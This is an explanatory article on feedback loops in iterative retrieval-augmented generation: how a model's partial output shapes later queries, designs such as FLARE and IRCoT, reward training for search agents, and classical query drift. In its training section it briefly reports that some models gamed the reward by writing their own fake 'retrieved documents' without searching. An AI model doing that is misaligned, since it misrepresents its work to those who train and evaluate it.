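# Feedback loops in iterative retrieval: when a model's partial output steers what it retrieves next

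## What a retrieval loop is and what counts as self-confirming drift

In a retrieval loop, a language model searches a collection of documents, writes something, and then searches again with a query that depends on what it wrote. Systems that answer questions from scientific papers, company files or the web often work this way. The model's partial output, which is the text it writes before its final answer, therefore affects which evidence it reads next. If the partial output contains a mistake, the next search may return a document that corrects it. Self-confirming drift occurs when the search returns more support for the mistake than a neutral search would have found, and the model then keeps the mistake.

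### Retrieval-augmented generation, and why one search is often too few

A language model's knowledge is set during training. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model therefore cannot answer questions about yesterday's news or a client's files, invents answers, and cannot point to the passage that supports a correct one. Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search step. A retriever uses a query to find passages in an outside collection, the system adds them to the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer from both. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which joined a trained model to a searchable store of documents and showed that replacing the store updates the system's knowledge.

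The simplest version searches once, using the user's question as the query. This is enough when a single passage holds the answer and resembles the question. It tends to fail on a multi-hop question, which requires facts from several documents, each found with the help of the one before. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi et al., 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and the Wikipedia page that the question retrieves does not mention where it was manufactured. The system first has to identify the manufacturer, Mack Rides, and then search for that company. The text it then needs has little in common with the original question, in wording or in meaning, so ranking the first search's results better would not easily find it.

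Their system used each newly written sentence of reasoning as the next query. With GPT-3 writing the sentences and a limit of 15 paragraphs per question, it found a larger share of the required paragraphs than a single search did, by 11 to 23 percentage points across all four test sets. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) describes the same process for a question about where the lead scientist who broke the Enigma code is buried. Once the system has confirmed that the scientist was Alan Turing, it searches for "Alan Turing burial place".

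In both cases the second query contains a name that came from the partial output, not from the user. The search needs the right name to find the second document, but a wrong name misdirects it. Designers therefore can't remove the link from text to query without losing its benefit. A single search isn't a safe alternative either because, as Tang and colleagues point out, it can't recover from a bad first query.

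A retrieval loop can improve results overall. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models on multi-hop chemistry questions and compared a retrieval loop with a condition in which the model received every correct passage at once. The loop did better, by up to 25.6 percentage points. They attribute part of the gain to runs in which later searches corrected an early wrong hypothesis. They also found runs in which the model's reasoning settled on an irrelevant fact and stayed there, which they call distractor latches.

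### Lexical and dense retrievers

How a wrong name affects a search depends on how the retriever ranks documents. A lexical retriever ranks them by the words they share with the query, and the standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones. A dense retriever converts the query and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) measure closeness by the dot product, sim(q, p) = E(q) · E′(p), where E and E′ are the trained networks that produce the two vectors. They give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage about an actor who played "the villain Sauron". A lexical retriever has trouble with this pair because "bad guy" and "villain" share no words, but a dense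 retriever can match them.

On one set of real Google questions, their dense retriever placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on another set, where people had written the questions while looking at the passages. Later results are also mixed. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) paired a carefully tuned BM25 with GPT-5.5 and answered 83.1% of the 830 difficult research questions in the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, more than the dense-retriever systems they compared it with. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) found that plain text matching beat dense search for every combination of model and software they tried when the results went straight into the prompt. When the results went into a file for the model to read, dense search won in half of the combinations.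 A study of feedback loops therefore has to cover both kinds of retriever.

### The loop in symbols

Let q₀ be the original question, D₀ the documents that a search for q₀ returns, and y₀ what the model writes after reading them. (Some systems skip this first search, and the model writes y₀ from memory.) Each later round, for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, has three steps:

- **Query:** qₜ₊₁ = Q(q₀, yₜ). A rule Q forms the next query from the original question and the partial output.
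- **Search:** Dₜ₊₁ = R(qₜ₊₁). The retriever R returns a short ranked list of documents.
- **Update:** yₜ₊₁ = M(q₀, yₜ, Dₜ₊₁). The model M reads the new documents and writes a new partial output.

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines the query in nearly the same way, as a function of the user's input and everything the model has generated so far. Systems differ mainly in the rule Q, which may use a whole draft, the latest sentence or a new question.

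An error in yₜ can reach yₜ₊₁ by two routes. The direct route is through the update step, where the model reads its own earlier text and may repeat the error. The other route, the only one that involves retrieval, is through the query and the documents it returns. A final answer does not show which route carried the error. Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, close the direct route by using the previous draft to search but leaving it out of the next prompt, which holds only the question and the retrieved paragraphs. An old mistake can then return only if the retrieved paragraphs lead the model back to it or the model makes it afresh.

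### An invented example

In this invented example, a collection holds ten short documents about a lighthouse at Carrow Point. Seven support the right answer to who designed it, Ada Venn, and three support a wrong one, Josef Hale. A simple lexical retriever counts how many different query words occur in each document, ignoring "who" and "the". It breaks ties by document number and returns the top three documents.

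The neutral query is the original question, "Who designed the Carrow Point lighthouse?" The mistaken query is a sentence from the model's partial output, "Josef Hale designed the Carrow Point lighthouse."

| No. | Text | Supports | Score, neutral query | Score, mistaken query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Venn designed the lighthouse at Carrow Point. | Venn | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | The Carrow Point lighthouse, which Venn designed, opened in 1871. | Venn | 4 | 4 |
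| 3 | Josef Hale designed the Carrow Point lighthouse. | Hale | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | Josef Hale, architect of the Carrow Point lighthouse, retired in 1880. | Hale | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | The Carrow Point lighthouse made Josef Hale famous as an architect. | Hale | 3 | 5 |
| 6–10 | Five records of Venn's drawings, fees and letters for the project. | Venn | 3 or fewer | 3 or fewer |

The two queries return these lists:

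| Query | First | Second | Third | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No. 1 | No. 2 | No. 3 | Venn 2, Hale 1 |
| Mistaken | No. 3 | No. 4 | No. 5 | Venn 0, Hale 3 |

Both searches use the same collection. The words "Josef" and "Hale" add two points to every document that contains them, which pushes all the evidence for Venn off the three-item list. The three sources in the second list all agree, and nothing in the list shows the model that its own query produced this agreement, or that seven of the ten documents name someone else.

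The benign case arises if document 10 instead reads "It was Ada Venn, not Josef Hale, who designed the Carrow Point lighthouse." The neutral query still returns documents 1, 2 and 3, because document 10 ties with them on four words and ties go to the lower document number. The mistaken query now returns documents 3, 10 and 4. Two of the three still support Hale, but the model also has an explicit correction that the neutral query would not have retrieved. Texts that refute an error usually have to name it, so a query containing the error can be a good way to find them.

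Shao and colleagues report a benign case. Asked for the height of the player who won an Australian football award in 2015, the model correctly named Jesse Hogan in its first draft but wrongly gave his height as 198 cm. The system added this draft to the question and searched again. It retrieved a page that lists Hogan at 1.95 m, and the second answer was correct. Presumably the correct name largely determined the search results, and the wrong height had little effect. A draft can get the answer wrong and still be a good query if the error doesn't steer the ranking.

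### Four failures that are easy to confuse

People use "drift" and "error loop" for several different problems. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which the model controls its own searches, lists retrieval drift, cascading failures and "compounded hallucination loops" as separate risks. A fourth problem, a bad document collection, can produce the same wrong answers without a loop.

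**Off-topic query drift** occurs when the query moves away from what the user asked. In the lighthouse example, the model's queries might shift to Hale's retirement and then to pensions in the 1880s. The results would support neither candidate. The system wastes searches and may never answer, but it gains no false evidence. Search engines that expand a query with words from their own top results had this problem long before language models did.

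**Ordinary error propagation** occurs when a later step takes an earlier mistake as given. Suppose the model answering the Lost Gravity question names the wrong manufacturer and then looks up that company's country. The search may return accurate pages about the company, but the final answer will still be wrong. The pages don't correct the error, but they don't confirm it either, because nothing in them supports the claim that the company built the ride. Errors can also propagate without a search, when a model reasons entirely from memory and builds on its own mistake.

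**A misleading collection** returns support for the error however the query is worded. If seven of the ten lighthouse documents named Hale, the neutral query would probably favour Hale too. In one condition, *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) placed fabricated documents among ten search results and gave models no earlier rounds to influence them. The models accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time with one fabricated document and at least 98.0% of the time with five or more. Because this happened without feedback, a system's acceptance of a falsehood after several searches does not by itself show that feedback occurred.

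In **self-confirming drift**, by contrast, the false support arises because an error in the partial output leads the retriever to documents that agree with it. This can happen even when the collection is sound and the query stays on topic, as in the lighthouse example. In the mechanism Mishra and colleagues describe, the retriever returns passages that appear to corroborate an invented claim, and the model becomes more confident in the claim.

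### Three conditions for self-confirming drift

An episode counts as self-confirming drift when all three of the following hold.

1. The query depends on the error. If yₜ had not contained the mistake, qₜ₊₁ would have been different.
2. The results favour the error more than a neutral query's results would. In the lighthouse example the share of documents supporting Hale is three out of three for the mistaken query and one out of three for the neutral one.
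3. The model keeps the error in yₜ₊₁, or grows more confident in it.

The neutral query in the second condition should look for the same fact as the actual query without naming a candidate answer. The original question will do for a one-step question, but usually not for a later step of a multi-hop question. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model drafts the sentence "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", when the correct university is Delaware. Searching with that sentence may retrieve misleading text. The neutral counterpart is "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" A system in ordinary use runs and logs only one of the two searches, so someone has to run the other to establish the second condition.

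Each condition can fail while the others hold. In the Jesse Hogan case, the query contained the error, but the results contradicted it. In the altered lighthouse collection, the results still favour Hale by two to one, and the outcome depends on whether the model gives enough weight to the explicit correction. A model may also keep a wrong answer after a balanced search, in which case the fault is in how it uses the results rather than in the retrieval.

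Experiments show that models differ in this way. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave models small fictional document collections with balanced evidence for a right and a wrong answer, and a keyword search that returned at most three documents. In some runs, the user's message included an incorrect seed hypothesis (a candidate answer placed in the model's context before it searches). They recorded whether the search returned any counter-evidence, meaning documents that support the correct answer, and whether the model opened any of those documents to read the full text.

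| Model | Fall in runs that surfaced counter-evidence (points) | Fall in runs that opened it (points) | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 21.2 |

The wrong seed changed what GPT-5.6 Luna's search found, which comes closest to the full pattern of self-confirming drift. Qwen3-Next usually still had the counter-evidence in its results but opened it much less often. GLM-5 found and opened it about as often as before but still lost 21 points of accuracy, so its fault was almost entirely in the update. Three Anthropic models in the same experiment showed no detectable loss. The seed came from a user rather than the model's own earlier text, so some of these losses may reflect deference to the user. Still, three models with sizeable drops in accuracy had three different faults, so the query,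 the results and the update need to be measured separately. Fixing the query, for example, would do little for GLM-5.

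## How partial output becomes the next query

Whether a mistake in the partial output reaches the retriever depends on the query rule Q. Designs differ in what text they send, what triggers a search, and how much of the original question the query keeps.

A question from the Bamboogle test set illustrates the differences: "When did the last king from Britain's House of Hanover die?" That was William IV, who died on 20 June 1837. It is easy to think of George III instead, who died in 1820. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a run in which a model made this mistake.

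The first four designs below date from 2022 and 2023. They prompt existing models, mostly from the GPT-3 family, without training them to search. OpenAI has since retired those models, so the scores are useful for comparing query rules but not for estimating current accuracy.

### Self-Ask: a written sub-question

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced Self-Ask in 2022. Its prompt contains worked examples that break a question into smaller ones, and the model continues the pattern. In an example that Jiang and colleagues reproduce, the question is whether Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins lived longer. The first follow-up question is "How old was Theodor Haecker when he died?" An intermediate answer follows, then the same question about Watkins.

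When the model writes a follow-up question, the system searches using only that question. The model answers it from the results, then either writes another follow-up or gives its final answer. The original question stays in the prompt, so it can influence the next follow-up, but the retriever never receives it.

For the Hanover question, a sensible first follow-up is "Who was the last king from Britain's House of Hanover?" This query names no candidate. If the model then wrongly answers "George III", the second follow-up will probably be "When did George III die?" That query omits the words "House of Hanover", which were the most likely to lead the search back to William IV.

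### IRCoT: the latest sentence of reasoning

IRCoT, which Trivedi and colleagues built for questions like the one about Lost Gravity, searches first with the original question and then with each new sentence of reasoning, whether or not the model needs more information. It stops when a sentence contains "answer is" or after eight steps.

How much of the original question remains in the next query is a matter of chance. For example, "The last king from Britain's House of Hanover was George III" repeats most of the question, but the sentence after it, "George III died on 29 January 1820", repeats almost none of it.

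Two features limit the damage from a wrong sentence. IRCoT adds new paragraphs to the earlier ones, up to the limit of 15, so the results for the original question normally stay in the prompt. The model also writes its final answer from a new prompt that contains the question and the collected paragraphs but not the earlier reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues found that this worked better than taking the answer from the reasoning. They also checked the reasoning by hand for 40 questions from each of four test sets and found IRCoT reduced factual errors by up to 50%.

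### ITER-RETGEN: the question plus the whole previous answer

ITER-RETGEN is the system of Shao and colleagues that corrected Jesse Hogan's height. Each search after the first uses the original question joined to the model's whole previous answer, including its reasoning. The designer fixes the number of rounds in advance, so nothing the model writes can trigger or prevent a search. The whole original question survives in every query, although the draft beside it is often longer. (A related method, HyDE, searches with a hypothetical document that the model writes before it has retrieved anything.)

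Adding the draft helped on balance. On the multi-hop test set HotpotQA, the first search returned a paragraph mentioning the answer for 49.5% of questions, and the second for 66.1%. Five more rounds raised this only to 67.1%.

Wrong drafts sometimes misdirected the search even when the full question was kept. Shao and colleagues read 20 HotpotQA answers that the scoring had marked wrong after two rounds. Five were correct, and in ten of the other 15, completely wrong reasoning in the first draft had misled the second search. The sample is small and contains only failures, so it does not show how often a wrong draft does harm.

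One of their success stories reached the correct answer but left a factual error in place. The question was whether you can get raclette, a melted-cheese dish, in the city where the YMCA has its headquarters. The first draft placed the headquarters in Paris, although the World YMCA is based in Geneva, and judged that Paris was unlikely to have the dish. The second search found a page saying that raclette is also popular in France, and the answer changed from no to yes. That answer is correct, so checking it alone would not reveal that the city was still wrong. "Paris" apparently came from a passage about a publishing house, which both searches returned. The first search used only the original question, so the draft did not cause that passage to appear, and this is not self-confirming drift.

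### FLARE: a draft of the next sentence

FLARE, by Jiang and colleagues, searches with what the model is about to write. It works as follows:

1. The system searches with the original question, and the model uses the results to write a first sentence.
2. The model drafts the next sentence without any retrieved documents.
3. The system checks the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the draft. If every token has a probability of at least θ, the system keeps the draft and returns to step 2.
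4. If any token falls below θ, the system builds a query from the draft, searches and discards the draft. The model writes the sentence again, using the new documents, the user's question and the text so far.

The system never searches after the first step when θ = 0, and searches for every sentence when θ = 1. Jiang and colleagues chose 0.8 for three of their four tasks and 0.4 for the fourth, a set of yes/no questions. On the yes/no questions, accuracy fell once the system searched for more than half of the sentences.

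On 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, a multi-hop test set, searching with each upcoming sentence gave 48.8% exact matches with the reference answer, compared with 39.0% when searching with each previous sentence. But Jiang and colleagues warn that a draft sentence carries "a risk of perpetuating errors", citing the false sentence about Joe Biden's university. They therefore added two ways to keep doubtful words out of the query.

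The first is masking, which deletes every token whose probability is below a second threshold, β. If the model is unsure of "George III", the query becomes "The last king from Britain's House of Hanover was".

The second method is to generate questions. The system finds each phrase with a probability below β and prompts another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for a question that the phrase would answer. Here that might be "Who was the last king from Britain's House of Hanover?" The system then runs one search per question and merges the results.

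Jiang and colleagues tested masking by varying β on the same 500 questions. The system gave 48.8% exact matches at β = 0 (no masking), 49.8% at 0.2, 51.0% at 0.4 and 50.6% at 0.6. They conclude that uncertain, erroneous words can distract the retriever. It is plausible that masking helps, but the best setting gained only 2.2 points, or 11 of the 500 questions, and some of that could be chance. Generated questions did about as well as masking on the two tasks where Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods.

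### Why masking misses confident errors

A token's probability measures how likely that word is to come next according to the model, not whether the resulting claim is true. A model that has learned a false association may give the wrong name a high probability. Jiang and colleagues rely on earlier findings that low probability often indicates missing knowledge. Those findings do not imply that high probability indicates correct knowledge, and Tang and colleagues describe models as poor judges of what they know.

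The two thresholds also leave a gap between them. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Jiang and colleagues used θ = 0.8 and β = 0.4. Suppose the model drafts "The last king from Britain's House of Hanover was George III", and every word except the name has a probability above 0.8. Treating the name as a single token, three invented probabilities give three outcomes:

| Probability of "George III" | Does FLARE search? | Query with masking |
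|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes | The last king from Britain's House of Hanover was |
| 0.6 | Yes | The last king from Britain's House of Hanover was George III |
| 0.9 | No | None, because the system keeps the sentence |

A confidence of 0.6 in the name is low enough to trigger a search but too high for the system to remove the name. At 0.9, the mistake becomes part of the text that later sentences build on. If the next draft is "George III died on 29 January 1820" and the model's confidence in the date is low, the system masks the date and searches for "George III died on". The generated-question variant has the same weakness because it also uses β to decide which phrases to ask about.

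Changing the thresholds does not solve this. A higher θ triggers more searches but leaves confident errors in the query. A higher β removes more errors, but also more of the correct words the retriever needs.

### How the early designs compare

Jiang and colleagues reimplemented the main types of query rule with the same model and lexical retriever, and tested them on 2WikiMultihopQA questions. A single search gave 39.4% exact matches, and searching with the previous sentence, as IRCoT does, gave 39.0%. Writing sub-questions in the style of Self-Ask gave 47.8%, and FLARE gave 51.0%.

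The result for searching with the previous sentence conflicts with the findings of Trivedi and colleagues, who saw a clear gain over a single search on the same test set. The rebuilt version kept only the two documents from the latest search, while IRCoT accumulates up to 15 paragraphs. This may explain part of the difference. If so, a loop that searches with its own sentences depends heavily on keeping the evidence it found earlier. Shao and colleagues compared their own design, ITER-RETGEN, with Self-Ask and found that neither was consistently better. With two rounds, ITER-RETGEN answered more HotpotQA questions correctly (71.2% against 64.8%) but did slightly worse on another test set, MuSiQue.

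### Search agents that write their own queries

Jiang and colleagues also tried letting the model write search commands in the middle of its answer. Only 42.4% of the answers were exact matches. The model tended to write too few queries, so the researchers had to raise the probability of the bracket that opens a command.

Current search agents still work in much this way, and many developers now train models to do so. Tang and colleagues explain that a pipeline's designer fixes the control flow in advance, including any loops, whereas an agent's model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often. The pattern of reasoning, searching and reading the results goes back to ReAct, a 2022 prompting method.

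*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of this loop. The prompt tells the model to reason each time it receives new information. If the model lacks some knowledge, it writes a query between two markers. The software extracts the query, runs the search and appends the top three passages to the running text. The model then reasons again, and the loop repeats until it marks a final answer or reaches its action limit.

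The model can write any text as its query. The original question, earlier reasoning and retrieved passages remain in its context, but they enter the query only if the model writes them into it. No threshold or mask keeps a mistaken belief out of the query. However, the model can also write a neutral query at any point, which IRCoT's rule does not allow.

Deep research systems extend the same loop to many web searches, run to answer a hard question or write a report. *PiCA* (2026) names WebDancer, WebLeaper and MiroThinker as popular agents that refine their own queries and summarise what they retrieve. These summaries are also partial output, so a mistake in one can shape a query many steps later, when the original page may no longer be in the model's context.

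### One mistake in every design

The table shows the query each design would issue after the model has taken George III to be the last king. The examples are invented, except for the last query, which comes from the run that Song and colleagues published.

| Design | Next query after the mistake | Names George III? | What survives of the original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Ask | When did George III die? | Yes | Only the request for a date of death |
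| IRCoT | The last king from Britain's House of Hanover was George III. | Yes | Most of it |
| ITER-RETGEN | The last king from Britain's House of Hanover was George III. He died on 29 January 1820. So the answer is 29 January 1820. When did the last king from Britain's House of Hanover die? | Yes | All of it |
| FLARE with masking, model unsure of the name | The last king from Britain's House of Hanover was | No | Most of it |
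| FLARE with a generated question, model unsure of the name | Who was the last king from Britain's House of Hanover? | No | Most of it |
| FLARE with masking, model sure of the name but not the date | George III died on | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Search agent | George III death date | Yes | Only the request for a date of death |

FLARE removes the name only when the model's confidence in it is low. IRCoT and ITER-RETGEN send the wrong name together with the description that should identify the right king, so a page about William IV may still rank well. The queries from Self-Ask, the search agent and the high-confidence version of FLARE contain no such description. Their results can be accurate but never mention William IV, unless the system also runs the original question as a fallback search.

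In the recorded run, the model misread a result of this kind. Working from memory, it had treated George III as the last Hanoverian king and wrongly assigned his son George IV to a different royal house. It then searched for George III's date of death and wrote that the date "confirms" he was the last king, although a date of death cannot show that. This looks like ordinary error propagation that the model treated as corroboration. The printed run omits the retrieved documents, so readers cannot check whether they favoured the error more than the results of a neutral search would have.

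### What a reward on the final answer teaches

The model in that run had learned to search by imitating 4,768 worked solutions. Song and colleagues trained another version by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each training question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. On the same question, this version first searched for "last king from Britain's House of Hanover", found William IV, and then searched for his date of death.

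The researchers trained the model in two stages. In the first, it earned half a point for searching at least once and half a point for correct formatting, whatever its answer. In the second, the reward was the word overlap between its answer and the reference answer, with a penalty for bad formatting. When the researchers skipped the first stage with a Llama model, it stopped searching and answered from memory. Some models wrote their own "retrieved documents" without issuing any query, so the researchers tightened the formatting rules to prevent this.

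Jin and colleagues used a simpler reward of one point if the final answer matched the reference exactly and zero otherwise. They excluded the retrieved passages from the training calculation, so the model learned only from text it had written. The model searched more often as training went on. Across seven test sets, their best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% exact matches, compared with 30.4% for a single search without this training. *ReSearch* (2025) also uses rewards on outcomes to train a model to search, with no labelled reasoning steps.

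A reward on the final answer can teach a model to search instead of relying on its memory. It may also discourage guessed names in queries, since a wrong guess usually leads to a wrong answer and a low score. Song and colleagues report that the imitation-trained models relied more on internal knowledge, which was often wrong. With a Qwen model, answers contained the reference answer for 60.6% of questions on average after reinforcement learning, against 50.1% after imitation training. But one pair of runs on the Hanover question does not show how often either version searches for a name it has only assumed.

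It is much harder to tell from the reward which query was good. A checker can often verify a single step of mathematical reasoning, but according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how reward-based training assigns credit, the value of a search depends on what it returns, which is unknown until it has run. *Search-R2* (2026) similarly notes that training for search agents usually evaluates the wording and timing of queries only through the final outcome.

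A common training method, GRPO, makes the problem concrete. It gives attempt i the credit

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that question. Suppose one of five attempts succeeds, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt gets a credit of about +1.79 and each of the others about −0.45. Every token that the model wrote in an attempt receives the same credit. A useless query in the successful attempt therefore gains as much as the query that found the answer, and a query that found half of the evidence in a failed attempt loses as much as one that found nothing. If all five attempts fail, the credit is zero throughout.

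*PiCA* describes this as mistakenly assigning high answer rewards to redundant queries and wrong intermediate answers. The raclette run would have earned the full reward even though it never corrected its mistake of placing the YMCA's headquarters in Paris.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific reward. They built 14,000 training questions with labels for the passages that support each step. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the usual reward plus extra credit for each query based on the new evidence it found. The average F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 51.25 to 54.34 across seven test sets. When they shuffled the extra credit among queries from different attempts at the same question, the score was 52.22, so most of the gain depended on crediting the right query.

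On 1,200 separate questions, the share of required evidence that the agent found rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, with almost no increase in the number of searches. Among questions with equal shares of evidence found, the new model's answers were not consistently better. The extra credit therefore seems to have improved the queries rather than the model's use of the results.

Even this reward does not require a model to establish a name before searching for it. A query built on a correct guess earns credit immediately, before any document has supported the guess. Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that withheld credit for a later step until the model had found the evidence for all earlier steps, but the score was lower, at 52.96.

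## Query drift in search engines that expand queries from their own results

In the systems described so far, a language model writes the text that becomes the next query. Decades earlier, search engines used a simpler feedback loop that copied words from the first results directly into a second query. Researchers tested these engines on collections where people had judged which documents were relevant, so they could measure how often the feedback helped and how often it led the search off topic.

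### Rocchio's update

The technique began with relevance feedback, in which a user marks some results as relevant or not relevant and the system adjusts the query. The standard formula is Rocchio's, which the SMART retrieval system popularised around 1970. It represents the query and each document as a vector with one number for each word in the vocabulary:

q′ = α·q₀ + β·(1/|Dᵣ|)·Σ d − γ·(1/|Dₙ|)·Σ d

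- q₀ is the original query and q′ is the new one.
- Dᵣ is the set of documents marked relevant and Dₙ the set marked not relevant. |Dᵣ| and |Dₙ| are the numbers of documents in them.
- The left-hand sum adds up the vectors d in Dᵣ, and the right-hand sum those in Dₙ. Dividing by the number of documents gives the average document of each set.
- α, β and γ set the weight of the original query, the relevant documents and the non-relevant documents.

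If the subtraction makes a word's weight negative, the system sets it to zero. Stanford NLP's *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm* suggests α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.15, because relevant examples are much more useful than non-relevant ones.

In pseudo-relevance feedback, the system assumes that its own top k results are relevant instead of asking the user to judge them. It then applies the same formula, usually with no negative examples. Stanford NLP's *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008) notes that this mostly works, but that if the query is about copper mines and the top results all concern mines in Chile, the query may drift towards documents about Chile.

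An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. The vocabulary has four words: copper, mines, Chile and Zambia. The query "copper mines" is (1, 1, 0, 0), and each document's vector counts how often it uses each word. To score a document, the system multiplies each count by the query's weight for that word and adds the products. It uses the two highest-scoring documents for feedback.

| Document | Vector | Score, original query | Score after one round | Score after two rounds, starting from the latest query |
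|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copper mining in northern Chile | (3, 1, 4, 0) | 4 | 22 | 40 |
| 2. Chile's largest mines | (1, 3, 4, 0) | 4 | 22 | 40 |
| 3. A copper mine in Zambia | (2, 1, 0, 2) | 3 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 4. A travel guide to Chile | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 1 | 11.5 | 22 |

The average of documents 1 and 2 is (2, 2, 4, 0), so the new query is (1, 1, 0, 0) + 0.75 × (2, 2, 4, 0) = (2.5, 2.5, 3, 0). "Chile", a word the user never typed, now has the largest weight, and the travel guide moves above the page about the Zambian copper mine in the ranking.

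The system correctly assumed that documents 1 and 2 were relevant, since both are about copper mines. The query drifted because both are also about the same country. If a user had marked documents 1 and 3 as relevant and document 4 as not relevant, the new query would have been (2.875, 1.6, 1.05, 0.75), and the Zambian page would have outscored the travel guide, 8.85 to 4.75.

A second round can make the drift worse. If the system starts from its latest query, it adds the same average again and gets (4, 4, 6, 0). The travel guide's score then rises from about 1.5 times the Zambian page's to 1.8 times. If the system returns to q₀ each time, the second round gives the same query as the first, because the top two documents have not changed. This is a simple case of re-anchoring, or giving the original question a fixed weight in each new query or ranking. Here it stops the drift from growing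 but does not undo the drift from the first round.

### RM3: a guaranteed share for the original query

RM3, a later form of pseudo-relevance feedback, works with probabilities. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, still use it as a strong baseline. It gives each word t the weight

P_RM3(t) = λ·P(t|q) + (1 − λ)·P(t|R).

P(t|q) is the word's share of the original query q, and P(t|R) is its estimated share of the text in relevant documents. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the original query counts. The system estimates P(t|R) from its top k documents, on the assumption that they are relevant:

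P(t|R) ∝ Σ P(t|d) · Π P(w|d)

The sum runs over the top k documents d, and the product runs over the words w of the original query. P(t|d) is roughly the fraction of words in document d that are t. The product is larger for documents that match the original query well, so those documents contribute more to the sum. The sign ∝ means the system then scales the results to add up to one.

In the copper mines example, documents 1 and 2 match the query equally well, and their combined text is 25% copper, 25% mines and 50% Chile. With λ = 0.5, the weights in the new query are 37.5% for copper, 37.5% for mines and 25% for Chile. Chile becomes the heaviest word only if λ is below one third. The user's own words always keep at least a share λ of the total weight, however poor the feedback documents are.

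A University of Massachusetts team used this kind of mixture at TREC, an annual evaluation of retrieval systems (Abdul-Jaleel, Allan and colleagues, *UMass at TREC 2004*, 2004). In one run, the team gave the original query half of the weight and divided the rest among 15 words from the top ten documents. In another, the original query kept 70%. Expansion also raised the average search time on 25 million web pages from 1.36 seconds to 26 in the simpler setup.

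### Better on average, worse for many queries

By the late 1990s, researchers knew that expansion could improve results but could also cause drift. In *Improving Automatic Query Expansion*, Mitra, Singhal and Buckley (1998) tried to choose better documents from which to expand the query. They first used hand-written Boolean filters, which test for combinations of words, and proximity constraints, which require the words to be near each other. They then built an automatic version that used the documents to estimate which words tend to occur together. Choosing documents more carefully often prevented drift and substantially improved the results, and the automatic version performed about as well as the best manual one.

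Most of these studies score a ranked list by average precision. At each rank where a relevant document appears, the researcher calculates the share of documents up to that rank that are relevant, then averages those shares over all relevant documents. If a collection has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of this score over all queries.

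Query expansion can raise mean average precision (MAP) while making the results worse for many queries. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2011) expanded queries for four collections in *Investigating Query-Drift Problem from a Novel Perspective of Photon Polarization*. On ROBUST2004, a set of difficult queries on news articles, MAP rose from 28.8% to 32.8%, but average precision fell for 44% of the queries. On the web collection WT10G, MAP rose from 20.2% to 21.7%, but average precision fell for 46% of the queries. On the other two collections, it fell for 22% and 28%.

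*Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization* (Collins-Thompson, 2009) proposed ways to measure this risk. An expansion failure is a query whose results get worse after expansion. R-Loss is the number of relevant documents lost through such failures, and gains on other queries do not offset it. Suppose expansion reduces the relevant documents in the top 20 from nine to four for one query and raises them from three to eight for another. The average number of relevant documents is unchanged, but R-Loss at 20 is five. The robustness index is (n₊ − n₋) / |Q|, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of queries that expansion helped and hurt, and |Q| is the total number of queries. These measures require human relevance judgements, which a live system does not have.

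Collins-Thompson applied them to 700 queries from six test sets. The table compares a strong standard expansion method with a more cautious version, REXP. Both gave the original query half the weight.

| Test set | MAP change, standard | MAP change, REXP | R-Loss at 20, standard | R-Loss at 20, REXP | Robustness index, standard | Robustness index, REXP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 1&2 | +31.9% | +33.2% | 117 | 27 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
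| TREC 7 | +13.8% | +15.1% | 23 | 12 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| TREC 8 | +15.5% | +14.5% | 29 | 19 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| WT10G | +5.2% | +14.0% | 59 | 29 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
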